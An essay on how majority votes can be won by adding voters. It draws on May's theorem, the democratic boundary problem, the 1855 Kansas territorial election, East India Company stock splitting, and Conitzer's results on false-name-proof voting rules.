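# Can majority votes on moral questions be gamed by the agents they govern?

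## Majority rule and the question of who votes

Under majority rule, each voter picks one of two options, and the option with more votes becomes the decision for the whole group. Groups use it for moral questions as well as practical ones, and several countries have held referendums on divorce and on abortion. If a town of 100 adults votes on whether to ban battery cages for hens, and 40 vote for the ban and 60 against, the cages stay.

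That result depends on what the hundred think and on only those hundred being in the electorate, the set of agents whose votes count in a given decision. If the 40 can bring in enough people who agree with them, the ban passes without any of the original residents changing their mind. *Voter creation* means changing a result by adding voters. The added voters may be real newcomers, nominees who hold a voting qualification on somebody else's behalf, or fake identities with no separate person behind them. If minds can run on computers, the added voters may also be copies of a voter already on the roll.

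### Why defer to a majority at all

The 40 think the town has made a moral mistake, but one reason for them to go along with it is fairness. The rule about cages binds everyone in town, the residents disagree, and giving each of them an equal say is a fair way to settle on one rule. In *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, the philosopher Arrhenius favors this kind of theory. He thinks the most promising account of the democratic ideal is about distributing influence justly. On the fairness view, 21 newcomers who will live under the rule have much the same claim to a say as anyone else in town, and a far stronger claim than 21 nominees who will never set foot there.

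A different answer treats the vote as evidence. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and they judge independently, a large majority is probably right (the Condorcet jury theorem makes this precise). The minority then has a reason to doubt its own opinion as well as a reason to comply. Voters who are added because of their views don't provide this evidence, even when they are real people with sincere convictions. Someone who recruits 21 people because they oppose battery cages learns nothing about battery cages from their votes.

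Some relativists go further and hold that the prevailing opinion in a society makes an act right or wrong there. Applied strictly to the town, this means that the 60 made battery cages permissible by thinking them so, and that 21 sincere opponents would make the cages wrong by moving in. A relativist can soften this by appealing to a society's settled attitudes instead of one day's ballots. Fake identities would then not count, because they have no attitudes, but a large enough group of sincere newcomers would still change the moral facts by arriving. The relativist also faces an awkward prior question about whose opinion determines who belongs to the society.

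### May's theorem and the price of a result

The standard formal argument for majority rule comes from the mathematician Kenneth May. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, considered a fixed number of voters choosing between two options. Hansen (2009), in slides that carry the same title, writes each ballot as 1 (for), −1 (against) or 0 (indifferent), and the group's decision in the same way, with 0 for a tie. May put four conditions on the rule that turns ballots into a decision:

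- *Decisiveness.* Every possible set of ballots yields exactly one result: for, against or a tie.
- *Anonymity.* Only the ballots matter, not who cast them. If two voters swap ballots, the result stays the same.
- *Neutrality.* The rule treats both options alike. If every voter reverses their ballot, the result reverses too.
- *Positive responsiveness.* If the result is a tie or a win for the proposal, and one voter then moves towards the proposal while nobody else moves, the proposal wins.

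Simple majority satisfies all four conditions, and May proved that no other rule does. By anonymity, the result depends only on how many ballots there are of each kind. Suppose equal numbers vote for and against. Reversing every ballot leaves those numbers unchanged, so the result must stay the same. Neutrality also requires the result to reverse, so it must be a tie. If one indifferent voter then votes in favour, positive responsiveness turns the tie into a win, and further votes in favour keep it a win. By neutrality, the same holds for the other side.

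The last steps of the proof also show how someone could game a vote by creating voters. Simple majority ignores indifferent ballots, so an outsider affects the count no more than a voter who abstains. Bringing the outsider in to vote for the ban therefore has the same effect as changing an abstention, counted as 0, to a vote for the ban, counted as 1. May's anonymity condition compares ballots within one electorate and does not settle who belongs in it. But once a newcomer is on the roll, anonymity gives her vote the same weight as anyone else's, regardless of how long she has lived there, who paid for her move, or whether she exists for any purpose other than this vote.

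In the town, 20 new voters for the ban produce a 60–60 tie and 21 produce a win. In general, if n people vote and m of them are on the losing side, the winners have n − m votes, and the losing side needs

n − 2m + 1

new voters. Since n − 2m is just the winning margin, the price of a result is the margin plus one, whatever the size of the electorate. A city of a million that splits 500,010 to 499,990 is exactly as exposed as the town: 21 newcomers reverse either vote.

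May's conditions are independent, so a group can give one up and keep the rest. Giving long-standing residents two votes breaks anonymity. Requiring a two-thirds majority for any change breaks neutrality, because it favours the status quo. A group worried about created voters must either give up a condition or control who gets onto the roll, because 21 votes are enough to win when all four conditions hold.

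Voters can also manipulate a vote by misreporting, which means casting a ballot that does not match their real preferences because they expect a better result from it. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that every deterministic voting rule based on rankings, if it allows three or more possible winners and is not a dictatorship, sometimes gives some voter a reason to misreport. Under simple majority rule with only two options, misreporting never helps, because voting against the option you prefer cannot make it more likely to win. But a two-option majority vote has no protection against someone changing the result by adding voters.

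The other is buying votes. The electorate stays fixed, and each opponent who switches moves the margin by two, so the 40 would need to buy only 11 of the 60 (honest persuasion would need the same number to switch). Each bought vote therefore moves the margin more than a newly created voter does. But the buyer has to find people who will sell, and can't get more votes than there are names on the roll. Creating voters has no such limit and needs no cooperation from existing voters.

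### The boundary problem

Adding voters, as every extension of the franchise does, is often good. Goodin's chapter in Bowman (2022), *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory*, describes how middle-class Britons who gained the vote in the reform of 1832 were in no hurry to share it with workers, since each extension dilutes existing votes. The workers were right to want the vote. Saying that the 21 newcomers in the town are gaming the vote, while the workers were claiming their due, requires an account of who should have been voting all along.

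The obvious democratic way to get one is to vote on it, and that fails at once. Who votes on who votes? A prior vote on that question needs an electorate too, and so on without end. The lawyer Ivor Jennings remarked in 1956 that the people cannot decide until somebody decides who the people are. The political scientist Frederick Whelan gave the difficulty its usual name, the *boundary problem*, in 1983. (Models exist in which a group does vote on its own membership, but they start from a group that somebody has already picked out.)

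Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, uses Northern Ireland to show why it matters who votes. Voters in Northern Ireland and in the Republic of Ireland had referendums on the Good Friday Agreement, while the government in London acted for people in Great Britain. An old-style Unionist would have wanted the whole United Kingdom to vote, or Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would have regarded either boundary as a kind of international gerrymandering. Both could be sincere democrats who fully accept majority rule, but majority rule cannot settle their disagreement about who should vote.

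Whelan concluded that democratic theory cannot solve the problem, because a method for group decisions presupposes the group. He thought this should temper the claims made for democracy. The political theorist Robert Dahl, who complained in 1970 that the great political philosophers had almost entirely neglected the question, came to a similar view. Arrhenius disagrees. He separates democracy as a decision method from democracy as an ideal. If democracy is only a method, whatever justifies the method should also settle who takes part, and nobody should expect the method to do so by itself. A utilitarian, for example, would distribute votes in whatever way produced the most welfare. If democracy is an ideal of fairly distributed power, the ideal itself helps determine who should get a share.

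This seems right, and it fits the reasons for deferring to majorities. Someone who values the vote as evidence should want voters who judge well and independently, while someone who values it as fair should want voters who have to live with the result. But this does little to settle the dispute, because defenders of fairness disagree about who has to live with the result.

### Which answers let a new voter in

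The most conservative answer is to keep the members the group already has. A newly created agent then has no automatic right to vote and must be admitted under the members' existing rule. This protects the town only as well as the admission rule does. If 30 days' residence is enough for membership, 21 people can rent rooms and become members in a month. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, points out a worse problem. If democracy takes the group as given, a community in which one person in a thousand votes is no less democratic than one in which every adult does, and the campaigns to enfranchise women and workers had no democratic argument behind them. He takes this as a refutation. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, adds that people have redrawn boundaries in ways that made democracy work better, and sees no reason to think this process is over.

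A second group of answers gives a vote to everyone the decision affects. This is most appealing when voters could otherwise push harm onto people outside the electorate. In a 2004 draft, Arrhenius imagines an American referendum on whether to hold a nuclear test over Nevada, where the fallout would harm Americans, or by the Mexican border, where it would harm only Mexicans. The voters choose the border. If existing states are the right electorates, that decision is not undemocratic.

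In 2007 Robert Goodin gave the most expansive version of the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it. Who is affected depends on what is decided, and that depends on who votes, so the principle is circular if it covers only those affected by the actual decision. Goodin avoided this by including everyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda would probably affect. He accepts that this points to a worldwide electorate for every decision. He thinks including people with nothing at stake does no harm, because they will vote at random and random votes make no difference to the outcome.

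In the town example, Goodin's argument holds for voters who really are indifferent. Twenty-one people tossing coins would overturn the 60–40 result only if every coin came up for the ban, about one chance in two million. They could easily decide a near tie, though, so "no difference" is a little too strong. Goodin notes in a footnote that the argument fails if the votes of the unaffected are not random, and gives the example of expatriates who can still vote in their old country. Created voters are a much clearer example, because somebody brought them in for how they would vote, and 21 of them would be certain to overturn the result.

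Miller's more basic objection to the principle is that being affected by a decision does not in itself entitle someone to vote on it. A job candidate has a great deal at stake in an appointment, but nobody thinks she should sit on the selection committee. Affected people can generally demand that decision-makers give their interests proper weight, and a vote is only one way of securing that. Miller also observes that a vote may do nothing for a minority, because the majority can carry on as before. The 40 in the town already know this, which is why an organiser counts newcomers instead of relying only on the principle that they deserve a say.

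The main rival principle gives a vote to everyone who is subject to the rules. Dahl stated an early form in 1989, saying that the electorate should include all adults whom the association's decisions bind. Miller finds this principle more plausible than the all-affected principle, since the state's laws shape the lives of those who live under them, and a vote gives some protection against domination. It is also meant to be narrower, but Goodin has argued that it isn't, because some state laws, such as those on terrorism and drug trafficking, now apply to people anywhere. Miller replies that a foreign law most people will never encounter does not shape their lives in the relevant way. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that the principle works best as part of the all-affected principle, which has to supplement it anyway. *Who Should Decide?* (2024) rejects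 both as general solutions.

The rivalry between the two tests matters less for voter creation than one would expect, because a real newcomer passes both on arrival. Before the 21 move in, the town's rule on cages does not bind them and perhaps does not affect them much. Afterwards it does both. An organiser who produces a new voter therefore also produces that voter's entitlement to vote. Goodin remarks that future people are certainly affected by present decisions and cannot vote only because they do not exist yet. An agent who can create new people at will removes that obstacle too.

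Tourists must obey the road rules of a country where they have no vote. Goodin suggests that existing practice gives the vote to those who intend to stay for the long term. That test would exclude 21 people who plan to leave the morning after the count, but only if someone could find out their plans.

Fake identities fail every one of these tests, since there is nobody for a rule to bind or affect, so the problem is detecting them. Copies of a mind are harder to exclude. Saunders (2012) argues in *Defining the demos* that democracy is about the agency of the people, so only agents can have a vote, and having interests is not enough. In Bowman's volume, Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg find that neither the affected nor the subjected principle excludes artificial intelligence as such. An AI system would have to be an agent and have interests of the kind that matter politically, and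 they are unsure whether any ever will. If a mind met those conditions, a copy of it would too. These tests apply to candidates one at a time, and none of them limits how many qualified candidates a single agent may create.

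## Kansas and the East India Company: electorates enlarged to win a vote

The 21 newcomers in the town are invented, but people have won real votes the same way, and the records of two cases are good enough to count at least some of the added voters. In the Kansas Territory in 1855, both sides of a vote on slavery brought in supporters. In London in the 1760s, large shareholders of the East India Company turned one vote into many by lending their shares to friends.

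### Slavery by popular vote

In the Kansas-Nebraska Act of 30 May 1854, the United States Congress set up governments for the land west of Missouri and repealed an 1820 ban on slavery there. The Act did not itself legalise slavery in the new territories, but left the decision to the people living in each one, an idea supporters called popular sovereignty. The clause in House Divided's *1854 Kansas-Nebraska Act* refers to a principle of "non-intervention by Congress with slavery". Settlers would elect a legislature, which would permit or forbid slavery, so the first legislative election in Kansas was in effect the vote on slavery.

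Section 23 of the same Act (Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes, *An Act to Organize the Territory of Kansas*) gave the vote at the first election to free white men over 21 who were "actual residents". The legislature would set the qualifications for every later election. Whoever won the first election would therefore choose the electorate for the rest, so the boundary problem came with an incentive to win that first vote.

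Almost nobody had settled in Kansas yet. The government had only just made the treaties with the Delaware and the Shawnee that opened the eastern part to settlers. Andrew Reeder, the first governor, defined a resident as someone who actually lived in Kansas, had no other home and honestly intended to stay. He set no minimum period of residence. According to Civil War on the Western Border's *The Contested Election of 1855*, he also made election judges, who accepted or refused each ballot, swear to turn away non-residents they believed had come just to vote.

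Opponents of slavery in Massachusetts responded to the Act by founding the New England Emigrant Aid Company. It organised parties of settlers, got them cheaper fares, and put money into sawmills and a hotel. KSGenWeb, a volunteer genealogy project that has transcribed the company's passenger lists, compares it to an old-time travel agent. The company was well known to want Kansas free of slavery, but the people it sent were moving there to live. Three parties left Boston in March 1855, on the 13th, the 20th and the 27th. The election was on the 30th, so the last party can hardly have arrived in time.

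Supporters of slavery in Missouri saw the company as a plot to pack the polls. Their leader, David Atchison, then a United States senator, made this case to a crowd at Weston, Missouri, in November 1854. According to a newspaper report reprinted in Cutler's *History of the State of Kansas*, Atchison said the abolitionists meant to "throw into Kansas a majority of votes" (Cutler was not neutral, and calls Atchison's followers ruffians). He argued that New Englanders a thousand miles away had no personal interest in the matter, whereas his listeners lived within a day's journey and their property depended on the outcome. He told Southerners to go and live in the territory, but he also said each county could easily send 500 young men to vote.

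### The election of 30 March 1855

Missourians first crossed into Kansas to vote on 29 November 1854, when the territory elected a delegate to Congress. In one district they kept a register of fake land claims, so that a man could enter his name and then say he had a claim in the territory. A committee of the US House of Representatives later judged 1,729 of the 2,833 votes illegal, including 584 of the 604 cast at one precinct. The illegal votes did not change the result, because the pro-slavery candidate, John Whitfield, also led among the legal votes.

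Reeder then had a census taken, which found 8,601 people and 2,905 eligible voters. In March the Missourians came back in much greater numbers, armed and carrying tents and provisions. Secret pro-slavery societies had organised them by county and assigned companies to nearly every district. About a thousand men camped in a ravine beside the polling place at Lawrence, the main free-state settlement. Cutler, drawing on the committee's findings, relates that this was more than they needed, so on the morning of the vote they sent companies of 150 to 200 men to neighbouring precincts.

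The committee published its findings in July 1856 as the *Report of the special committee appointed to investigate the troubles in Kansas*, usually called the Howard report after its chairman, William Howard of Michigan. Its members compared the poll books with the census and took sworn testimony. These are some of the counts, from the table that Cutler reprints:

| Place | Eligible voters in the census | Votes cast | Judged legal | Judged illegal |
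|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence | 369 | 1,034 | 232 | 802 |
| Leavenworth | 385 | 964 | 150 | 814 |
| Marysville | 24 | 328 | 7 | 321 |
| Gum Springs | 50 | 59 | 59 | 0 |
| Whole territory | 2,905 | 6,307 | 1,410 | 4,908 |

The counts of legal and illegal votes for the whole territory add up to 11 more than the number of votes cast, and in several districts the committee could only estimate how many votes were legal. These errors would have to be very large to matter, because pro-slavery candidates received 5,427 votes and free-state candidates 791, and the illegal votes alone outnumbered the eligible voters in the census by about 2,000.

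More than half of the eligible voters also stayed away or left without voting, and fear was an important reason. At Bloomington, armed men smashed the window of the house where the judges sat, tried to lever the building off its foundations, and gave two judges five minutes to resign or die. The Missourians won both by adding voters and by frightening off eligible ones, and the vote totals don't show how much each contributed.

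### Why the residence rule failed

Reeder's rule depended on a man's intentions, and in practice the only evidence of them was his own word. At Lawrence a judge named Abbott asked a Missourian to take the governor's oath. While they argued, one of the Missourians' commanders, Samuel Young, offered his own vote. He swore that he was a resident, but told Abbott it was none of Abbott's business whether he meant to make Kansas his future home. The judges accepted the vote. Young then announced there was no point in swearing in the others, since they would all swear as he had, and Abbott resigned.

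*A Political Text-Book for 1860*, which reprints the committee's account of each district, describes another voter who, to show he was a resident, cut some poles, laid them in a square, and said that gave him a land claim. Before the election, a pro-slavery broadside had encouraged such claims by pointing out that the law did not require a voter to have a house. Robert Cummings, whom the Missourians installed as an election judge at Lawrence, held that a man could vote if he had been in Kansas "but an hour". At one precinct some men used fake identities to vote eight or nine times, changing their hats and coats and giving a new name each time.

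In a few cases, even an honest judge would have found it hard to decide who was a resident. William Richardson, whom the Missourians helped elect to the upper house, had a sawmill in Kansas and generally stayed there during the week, but he went home most Saturday nights to his wife and daughter on his farm in Missouri. Some other people from Missouri ranged cattle in Kansas or built cabins on land they had marked out there. The committee decided that these people were not residents "in any just or legal sense". That seems the right reading of Reeder's definition, which excluded anyone with another home, but Richardson's residency was still open to dispute.

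If the judges had admitted only the men named in the census, they would have kept out the Missourians, but also every genuine settler, on either side, who had arrived in the previous month. The names were available, and in one district the committee found only 62 of them among the 417 on the poll book. But the census was already out of date by election day. Gum Springs, where the vote was apparently fair, had nine more legal votes than the census had listed voters there.

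A minimum period of residence is easier to check than an intention, and the free-state settlers adopted one when they wrote their own constitution at Topeka that autumn. Under the rule in The Kansas Financier, a voter had to have lived in Kansas for thirty days before the election on the constitution. It would also have disqualified some free-state voters had it applied the previous March. A free-state candidate at Lawrence testified that fifty or sixty recently arrived emigrants had voted there, a few of them after less than 48 hours in the territory.

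No rule would have helped much on 30 March itself, though, because the crowd could replace any judge who tried to apply it. The committee's majority concluded that Kansas could not hold a fair election without a new census, a strict election law, impartial judges and federal troops at every polling place. Correcting the result afterwards was no easier. Reeder ordered fresh elections in some of the districts where residents had protested, but in the fifteenth district nobody thought it safe to protest. When the legislature met in July, its pro-slavery majority expelled the free-state men who had won the new elections. The Act let that legislature set the qualifications for later elections, and the Republican platform of 1856 complained that Kansans now had to take test oaths to vote.

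### Would the settlers have voted the same way?

Two of the three committee members, Howard and John Sherman, opposed the spread of slavery. The third, Mordecai Oliver of Missouri, had made a speech at one of the polling places on election day, and listeners thought he was excusing the Missourians for voting. His colleagues were satisfied that he had not voted himself. In the minority report that Cutler summarises, Oliver maintained that the legislature was legal and its laws valid.

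The majority thought the invasion had changed the result. They said that without it, the settlers would have elected 14 free-state and 7 pro-slavery members to the lower house, with 5 seats doubtful. For the upper house, they estimated 7 free-state and 3 pro-slavery members, with 3 seats doubtful.

Alexander Stephens, a congressman from Georgia and later vice-president of the Confederacy, attacked this estimate in the House. He argued that illegal votes should void an election only if they changed the result. The census recorded where each settler had come from, and in *Speech of Hon. Alexander H. Stephens, of Georgia*, he counted 652 more legal voters from the South than from the North. By his count, northerners were a majority in only three of the fourteen districts for the lower house. He added that many more southerners had arrived between the census and the election.

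Stephens's legal principle is reasonable, and courts still use versions of it. His evidence is weaker than it looks because it assumes that southerners would vote for slavery, and a settler's birthplace was only a rough guide to his vote. The committee heard that resident settlers at Tecumseh were free-state by four to one, and that some pro-slavery residents elsewhere were so disgusted by the Missourians that they changed sides. Stephens himself mentions northerners who voted for pro-slavery candidates because they found their own side's candidates too extreme. But the committee was also guessing, from the testimony of people with strong views. Once thousands of outsiders have voted and half the residents have stayed at home, nobody can establish how the original electorate would have voted. Punishing the culprits does not recover that evidence of what the group thought.

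### The people with no vote

The census counted 192 enslaved people in Kansas. They could not vote on slavery, and neither could free Black men or any women. Native Americans generally could not vote either, although the Leavenworth judges let some Wyandot men vote while turning away some Delaware men. The free-state side did not push for a wider electorate. When its supporters voted on the Topeka constitution, they also approved a ban on free Black people settling in the state.

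Atchison's speech is awkward for the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote, because he appealed to something very like it. He argued that Missourians should have a say because they would suffer if Kansas became free. Some probably were affected, since a free territory next door would have made it easier for the people they enslaved to escape. But the enslaved people of Missouri, about 87,000 in the 1850 census, had far more at stake in having free soil across the border than their owners did, and nobody proposed to bring them to the polls. Anyone who applied the principle consistently would have to give enslaved people a vote before giving one to other Missourians.

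Even if the residence rule had worked perfectly, it would have left all of these people out. It would have protected the free white men of Kansas from being outvoted by free white men from Missouri. That protection had some value, but the moral question was whether other people could be enslaved.

### How Kansas became a free state

The 1856 report shifted opinion in the North but did not remove the legislature. By then each side in Kansas was holding its own votes and ignoring the other's. In August the House unseated Whitfield by 110 votes to 92, then refused by 113 to 88 to seat Reeder, whom the free-state settlers had chosen in their own election.

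By 1857 territorial law required six months' residence to vote for the legislature, and the fraud shifted from bringing in voters to inventing votes. That October, as a proclamation in *Important from Kansas* recounts, three precincts in McGee County returned more than 1,200 votes. The county had fewer than a hundred qualified voters and had cast 14 votes in June. Writing 1,200 false votes on a return was far cheaper than bringing in 1,200 men and keeping them there for six months. The territory's officials threw out the returns from McGee and from another precinct, Oxford, which gave the free-state party its majority in the new legislature.

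A pro-slavery constitution drafted at Lecompton went to the voters that December, but free-state voters largely boycotted the poll. In a second vote in January 1858, which pro-slavery voters boycotted, more than 10,000 people rejected it. A third vote in August rejected it by about six to one. In 1859 the voters ratified the Wyandotte Constitution, which banned slavery and which free-state Kansans hoped would end the argument (Cheatham, 1998). It still limited the vote to white men. Congress admitted Kansas as a free state only after several southern states had seceded and their senators had left. President Buchanan signed the bill on 29 January 1861, according to the Kansas Historical Society's *Politics and Government in Kansas Territory* (2010).

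Free-state voters eventually won elections in Kansas, after immigration had transformed the electorate. Kansas Territory had about 107,000 inhabitants by 1860. The Emigrant Aid Company had brought at most a few thousand of them, and most of the others had come for land.

### One vote for £500

The East India Company was a trading company that, by the 1760s, effectively ruled Bengal. Its shareholders, called proprietors, met in London, elected 24 directors every year and could vote on company policy. Their votes helped to decide who governed and taxed millions of people who had no vote in the company. The proprietors mostly thought these votes were about dividends and jobs.

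A proprietor with £500 of stock had one vote, the same as a proprietor with £50,000. An earlier charter had favored large holders slightly more. *The Government of India*, a digest of the statutes, records that from 1698 a member could cast up to five votes. Someone who had owned stock for only an hour could vote, and Cummings later made the same point about Kansas.

Anyone with a large holding could exploit this. A man with £10,000 of stock could transfer it in parcels of £500 to twenty friends, clerks or relations the day before a ballot. He had to trust them to vote as he wished and transfer it back afterwards, but he turned his one vote into twenty for the price of the transfer fees. Contemporaries called this splitting. It was most notorious in the contest of 1763 between Robert Clive, who had made a vast fortune in Bengal, and Laurence Sulivan, the dominant figure among the directors.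 Macaulay, in his essay on Clive, says that Clive spent £100,000 on stock and divided it among nominal proprietors he could rely on. At £500 each that is 200 votes, if Macaulay means the face value of the stock. Sulivan's friends were also splitting stock, and Clive lost.

The nominees were real people with stock registered to them in the company's books, so a check for fake identities would have passed every one of them. But they had no interest of their own in how the vote went, because the profits and losses on the stock belonged to someone else.

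### Six months, then a year

In 1767 Parliament passed an Act that barred proprietors from voting until they had held their stock for six months, with exceptions for stock acquired through inheritance or marriage, among other routes. The exceptions were sensible, since inherited stock, for example, changed hands because someone had died and not to create a voter.

The Act ended the overnight transfer, but the organisers started earlier. One critic of the company complained that every year, six months before the election, directors brought in a considerable number of temporary stockholders, who handed back their "fictitious qualifications" once they had voted. The critic added that the directors did so at the risk of their own fortunes, which shows that the holding period made the practice financially riskier but did not stop it.

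Suppose that £500 of stock trades at twice its face value and pays a dividend of 10 percent a year on the face value, and that an organiser can borrow at 5 percent. (These are round figures, chosen to be plausible for the period.) He borrows £1,000, buys the stock and puts it in a nominee's name for six months. The nominee passes on the half-year's dividend of £25, which covers the £25 he owes in interest. But if the stock's price falls by a tenth, he loses £100 on that one vote, or £10,000 if he has created a hundred votes.

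In 1769, Sulivan and his allies borrowed heavily to split stock early enough to vote in the April election, and he got back on to the board. In May, bad news from India made the share price fall sharply and left several of the organisers with debts they could not pay. The holding period had exposed them to this risk but had not stopped them from creating votes, because they expected to win control of the company and were willing to take the risk.

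Parliament tried again with the Regulating Act of 1773. To vote, a stockholder now had to have held £1,000 of stock for twelve months. Holders of £3,000 got two votes, those with £6,000 got three, and those with £10,000 or more got four. The Act also gave directors four-year terms and put only six of the 24 seats up for election each year, so winning one election was no longer enough to take over the whole board.

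The extra votes were a clever idea, since a proprietor who already has four votes has less reason to split. They reduced the gain from splitting without removing it:

| Stock held | Before 1773: kept together | Before 1773: split | From 1773: kept together | From 1773: split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £3,000 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| £6,000 | 1 | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| £10,000 | 1 | 20 | 4 | 10 |
| £100,000 | 1 | 200 | 4 | 100 |

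There is a general condition behind these numbers. Write v(s) for the number of votes that a holding of size s carries. Splitting a holding into parts a and b never gains votes if

v(a + b) ≥ v(a) + v(b)

for every a and b. The scale of 1773 breaks this condition: v(£10,000) is 4, while two holdings of £5,000 carry 2 votes each, which is no gain, but ten of £1,000 carry 10. One vote for every full £1,000 would satisfy it. Clive would then have had 100 votes from his £100,000 with no need for nominees, and he could have outvoted 99 small proprietors quite openly. A company can live with that, and most modern companies do. A town that votes on a moral question presumably does not want to give a rich resident a hundred votes in order to stop him hiring a hundred nominees.

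The reform of 1773 made created votes more expensive. The same money in stock bought half as many votes, and the organiser had to carry the risk of a falling price for twice as long. But the reform also took the vote away from 1,246 small proprietors, most of whom had presumably never split any stock. In 1783 a select committee of the House of Commons harshly criticised the change in a report largely by Edmund Burke. The reform rested on the assumptions that a smaller electorate would be less prone to faction and that richer voters would be more honest, both of which the committee thought were often false.

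Adam Smith reached a similar view in *The Wealth of Nations*. He wrote that a man would buy £1,000 of India stock just for the influence its vote gave him, and would care little about the dividend, or even the value of the stock, so long as he could place his friends in good posts for a few years. Such a buyer satisfies every requirement of the Act, because he owns his shares outright rather than as a nominee and has held them for a year. Parliament had taken stock ownership as a sign that someone cared about the company's welfare, but the sign became unreliable once votes were valuable enough to buy for their own sake.

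In 1784 Parliament passed Pitt's India Act, which put the company's political business under a government board and barred the proprietors from overturning decisions the board had approved. A vote in the general court now had much less power, so there was less reason to split stock to create more votes. Any later decline in splitting is therefore hard to credit to the holding period, because several things had changed at once and the vote's reduced power may have mattered most.

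### Settlers, day voters and nominees

A residence period partly turns a created voter into a genuine one. If an organiser sends a man to Kansas and the law makes him wait six months to vote, he has to eat, find shelter and probably plant something. By the end he may well have a farm there and a strong opinion about who governs the place. But a nominee who holds £500 of East India Company stock for six months is no more of an investor at the end than he was at the start, because the man who lent him the stock bears the cost and the risk. To exclude such nominees, the shareholding rule would have had to depend on who kept the dividends and who bore the losses, which are much harder to observe than a date of transfer. For waiting periods imposed on copies of digital minds, it will similarly matter whether a copy acquires a life of its own while it waits.

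The Missourians of 1855 fall between the two. They were real people, and unlike the nominees, they had sincere and very strong opinions and nobody was paying them to pretend. But on the fairness view they are disqualified, because many left for home as soon as they had voted, and the laws they had voted for would bind other people.

Sponsored settlement may also have been a way of gaming the vote. It certainly created voters, as the Missourians emphasized. Some said they had come only to offset the company's men, although the committee found that most made no such claim. At Burr Oak, some said they were voting because eastern emigrants had arrived, but there were no eastern emigrants there.

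The better objection is about motive and selection. The company recruited in New England, where opponents of slavery were easy to find, and paid some of the costs of getting them to the polls. To anyone who treats a vote as evidence, a free-state majority made up of such settlers would have been worth no more than a majority of nominees. (A strict relativist would have to say that whether slavery was wrong in Kansas depended on steamboat fares.)

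The objection fails on the fairness view, and fairness is the better reason for letting residents decide how they will live together. The emigrants were going to live under the laws they voted for. Unlike the 21 newcomers in the town, they were not overturning an established community's decision. The Act had opened an almost unsettled territory to everyone and left the question to whoever settled there. Southerners had the same right to organise emigration, and Atchison urged them to use it. If moving somewhere partly for political reasons is gaming, many ordinary migrants are guilty of it, and a rule against it would require officials to judge why each person had moved.

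That defence covers people who stay, but not the emigrants whom some people accused of voting within two days of arriving and going home soon after. Topeka's thirty-day rule was a fair way to separate the two groups without asking about motives. The defence also does not make the Kansas procedure a good one. Because residents decided and anyone could become a resident, the side that could move and keep more people would win. The 192 enslaved people counted in the census had no say in who came.

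## Anonymous polls: what is possible when one agent can vote many times

In Kansas, a few men voted eight or nine times each by changing their hats and coats. Anyone with spare email addresses can also vote repeatedly in an online poll, where no election judge is there to recognise them. Suppose the town puts its question about battery cages to such a poll and the organisers receive 100 ballots from 100 accounts. They can't tell whether 100 residents sent them or one resident sent 60.

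The organisers could try to find out who is behind each account, or they could look for a way of counting votes that gives nobody a reason to open a second account. A rule is *false-name-proof* if no agent can gain by casting additional votes, whatever that agent wants and however everyone else votes. Simple majority fails this test because if the town is split 50–50, any resident can win by voting a second time.

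False-name-proofness is easy to achieve on its own. A rule that ignores the ballots and flips a coin has it, since extra ballots change nothing. A useful rule also has to respond to what people want, and the organisers need people to vote. *Voluntary participation* means that no voter ever does better by staying away. A rule that is false-name-proof and satisfies voluntary participation is *anonymity-proof*. The coin flip is anonymity-proof too, and it is neutral, meaning that it treats both options alike. The remaining question is how much more responsive to voters a neutral, anonymity-proof rule can be.

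### Conitzer's theorem

The answer is hardly any better. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, considered rules that take each voter's full ranking of the options and may use chance to pick a winner. He proved that the neutral anonymity-proof rules are exactly those that work like this:

1. With some fixed probability k, pick one of the options at random and ignore the ballots.
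2. Otherwise, draw two of the options at random. If there is at least one ballot and every ballot ranks the same one of the two higher, that one wins. If the ballots disagree, flip a fair coin between them.

The designer can choose only k. Setting k to 1 gives pure chance, and setting it to 0 makes the rule as responsive as possible.

In a vote on two options there is only one pair to draw, so with k at 0 the rule gives a unanimous town what it wants and flips a coin in every other case. With more options, even a unanimous favourite can lose, because it has to be in the pair that the rule draws. If 100 residents all put the same option first out of ten, that option wins only one time in five, because it appears in 9 of the 45 possible pairs.

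### Why a 99 to 1 vote ends in a coin flip

The proof is short for two options. Let P(x, y) be the probability that the ban on cages passes when x ballots favour it and y oppose it.

Take a resident who favours the ban and hasn't voted. Voluntary participation requires that her vote does not hurt her side:

P(x + 1, y) ≥ P(x, y)

Now take a resident who favours the ban and has already voted, so that x is at least 1. False-name-proofness requires that a further vote does not help him:

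P(x + 1, y) ≤ P(x, y)

In both cases, the poll receives one more ballot for the ban. When x is at least 1, both conditions apply, so the two probabilities must be equal. Once somebody has voted for the ban, more votes for it therefore have no effect, and the same is true of votes against it.

Suppose 99 ballots favour the ban and one opposes it. Taking away one supporting ballot leaves the probability as it was, and so does taking away the next. After 98 steps one ballot remains on each side:

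P(99, 1) = P(98, 1) = … = P(1, 1)

With one vote on each side, swapping the two ballots leaves the count unchanged, but neutrality requires the swap to exchange the two outcomes' probabilities. The probabilities must therefore be equal, so P(1, 1), the ban's chance of passing, is one half. The argument applies equally to a vote of 99 million to 1.

This argument does not apply to unanimous votes, because the losing side has no ballots to remove. P(x, 0) must be the same for every x of at least 1, but the designer can set it anywhere from one half to 1 by choosing k, since P(x, 0) = 1 − k/2.

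Both inequalities describe the addition of one vote, which may be an agent's first or second. The rule must accept a first vote and ignore a second, but an anonymous poll provides no way to distinguish them. May's conditions for majority rule don't create this problem because they assume a fixed number of voters.

Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, showed that any rule that has both properties and does not use chance must be anonymous, so a designer cannot keep both by giving different names different weights. Suppose a voter's ballot is submitted again under a new name. By the argument above, the result stays the same. Deleting the original ballot also leaves the result the same, because it duplicates the copy that remains. The ballot has now moved from one name to another without changing the result, so names cannot matter.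 As an example of a rule that is not anonymous, they describe a platform that follows the opinion of one public figure. If she has no account, someone else can open one in her name and decide every result.

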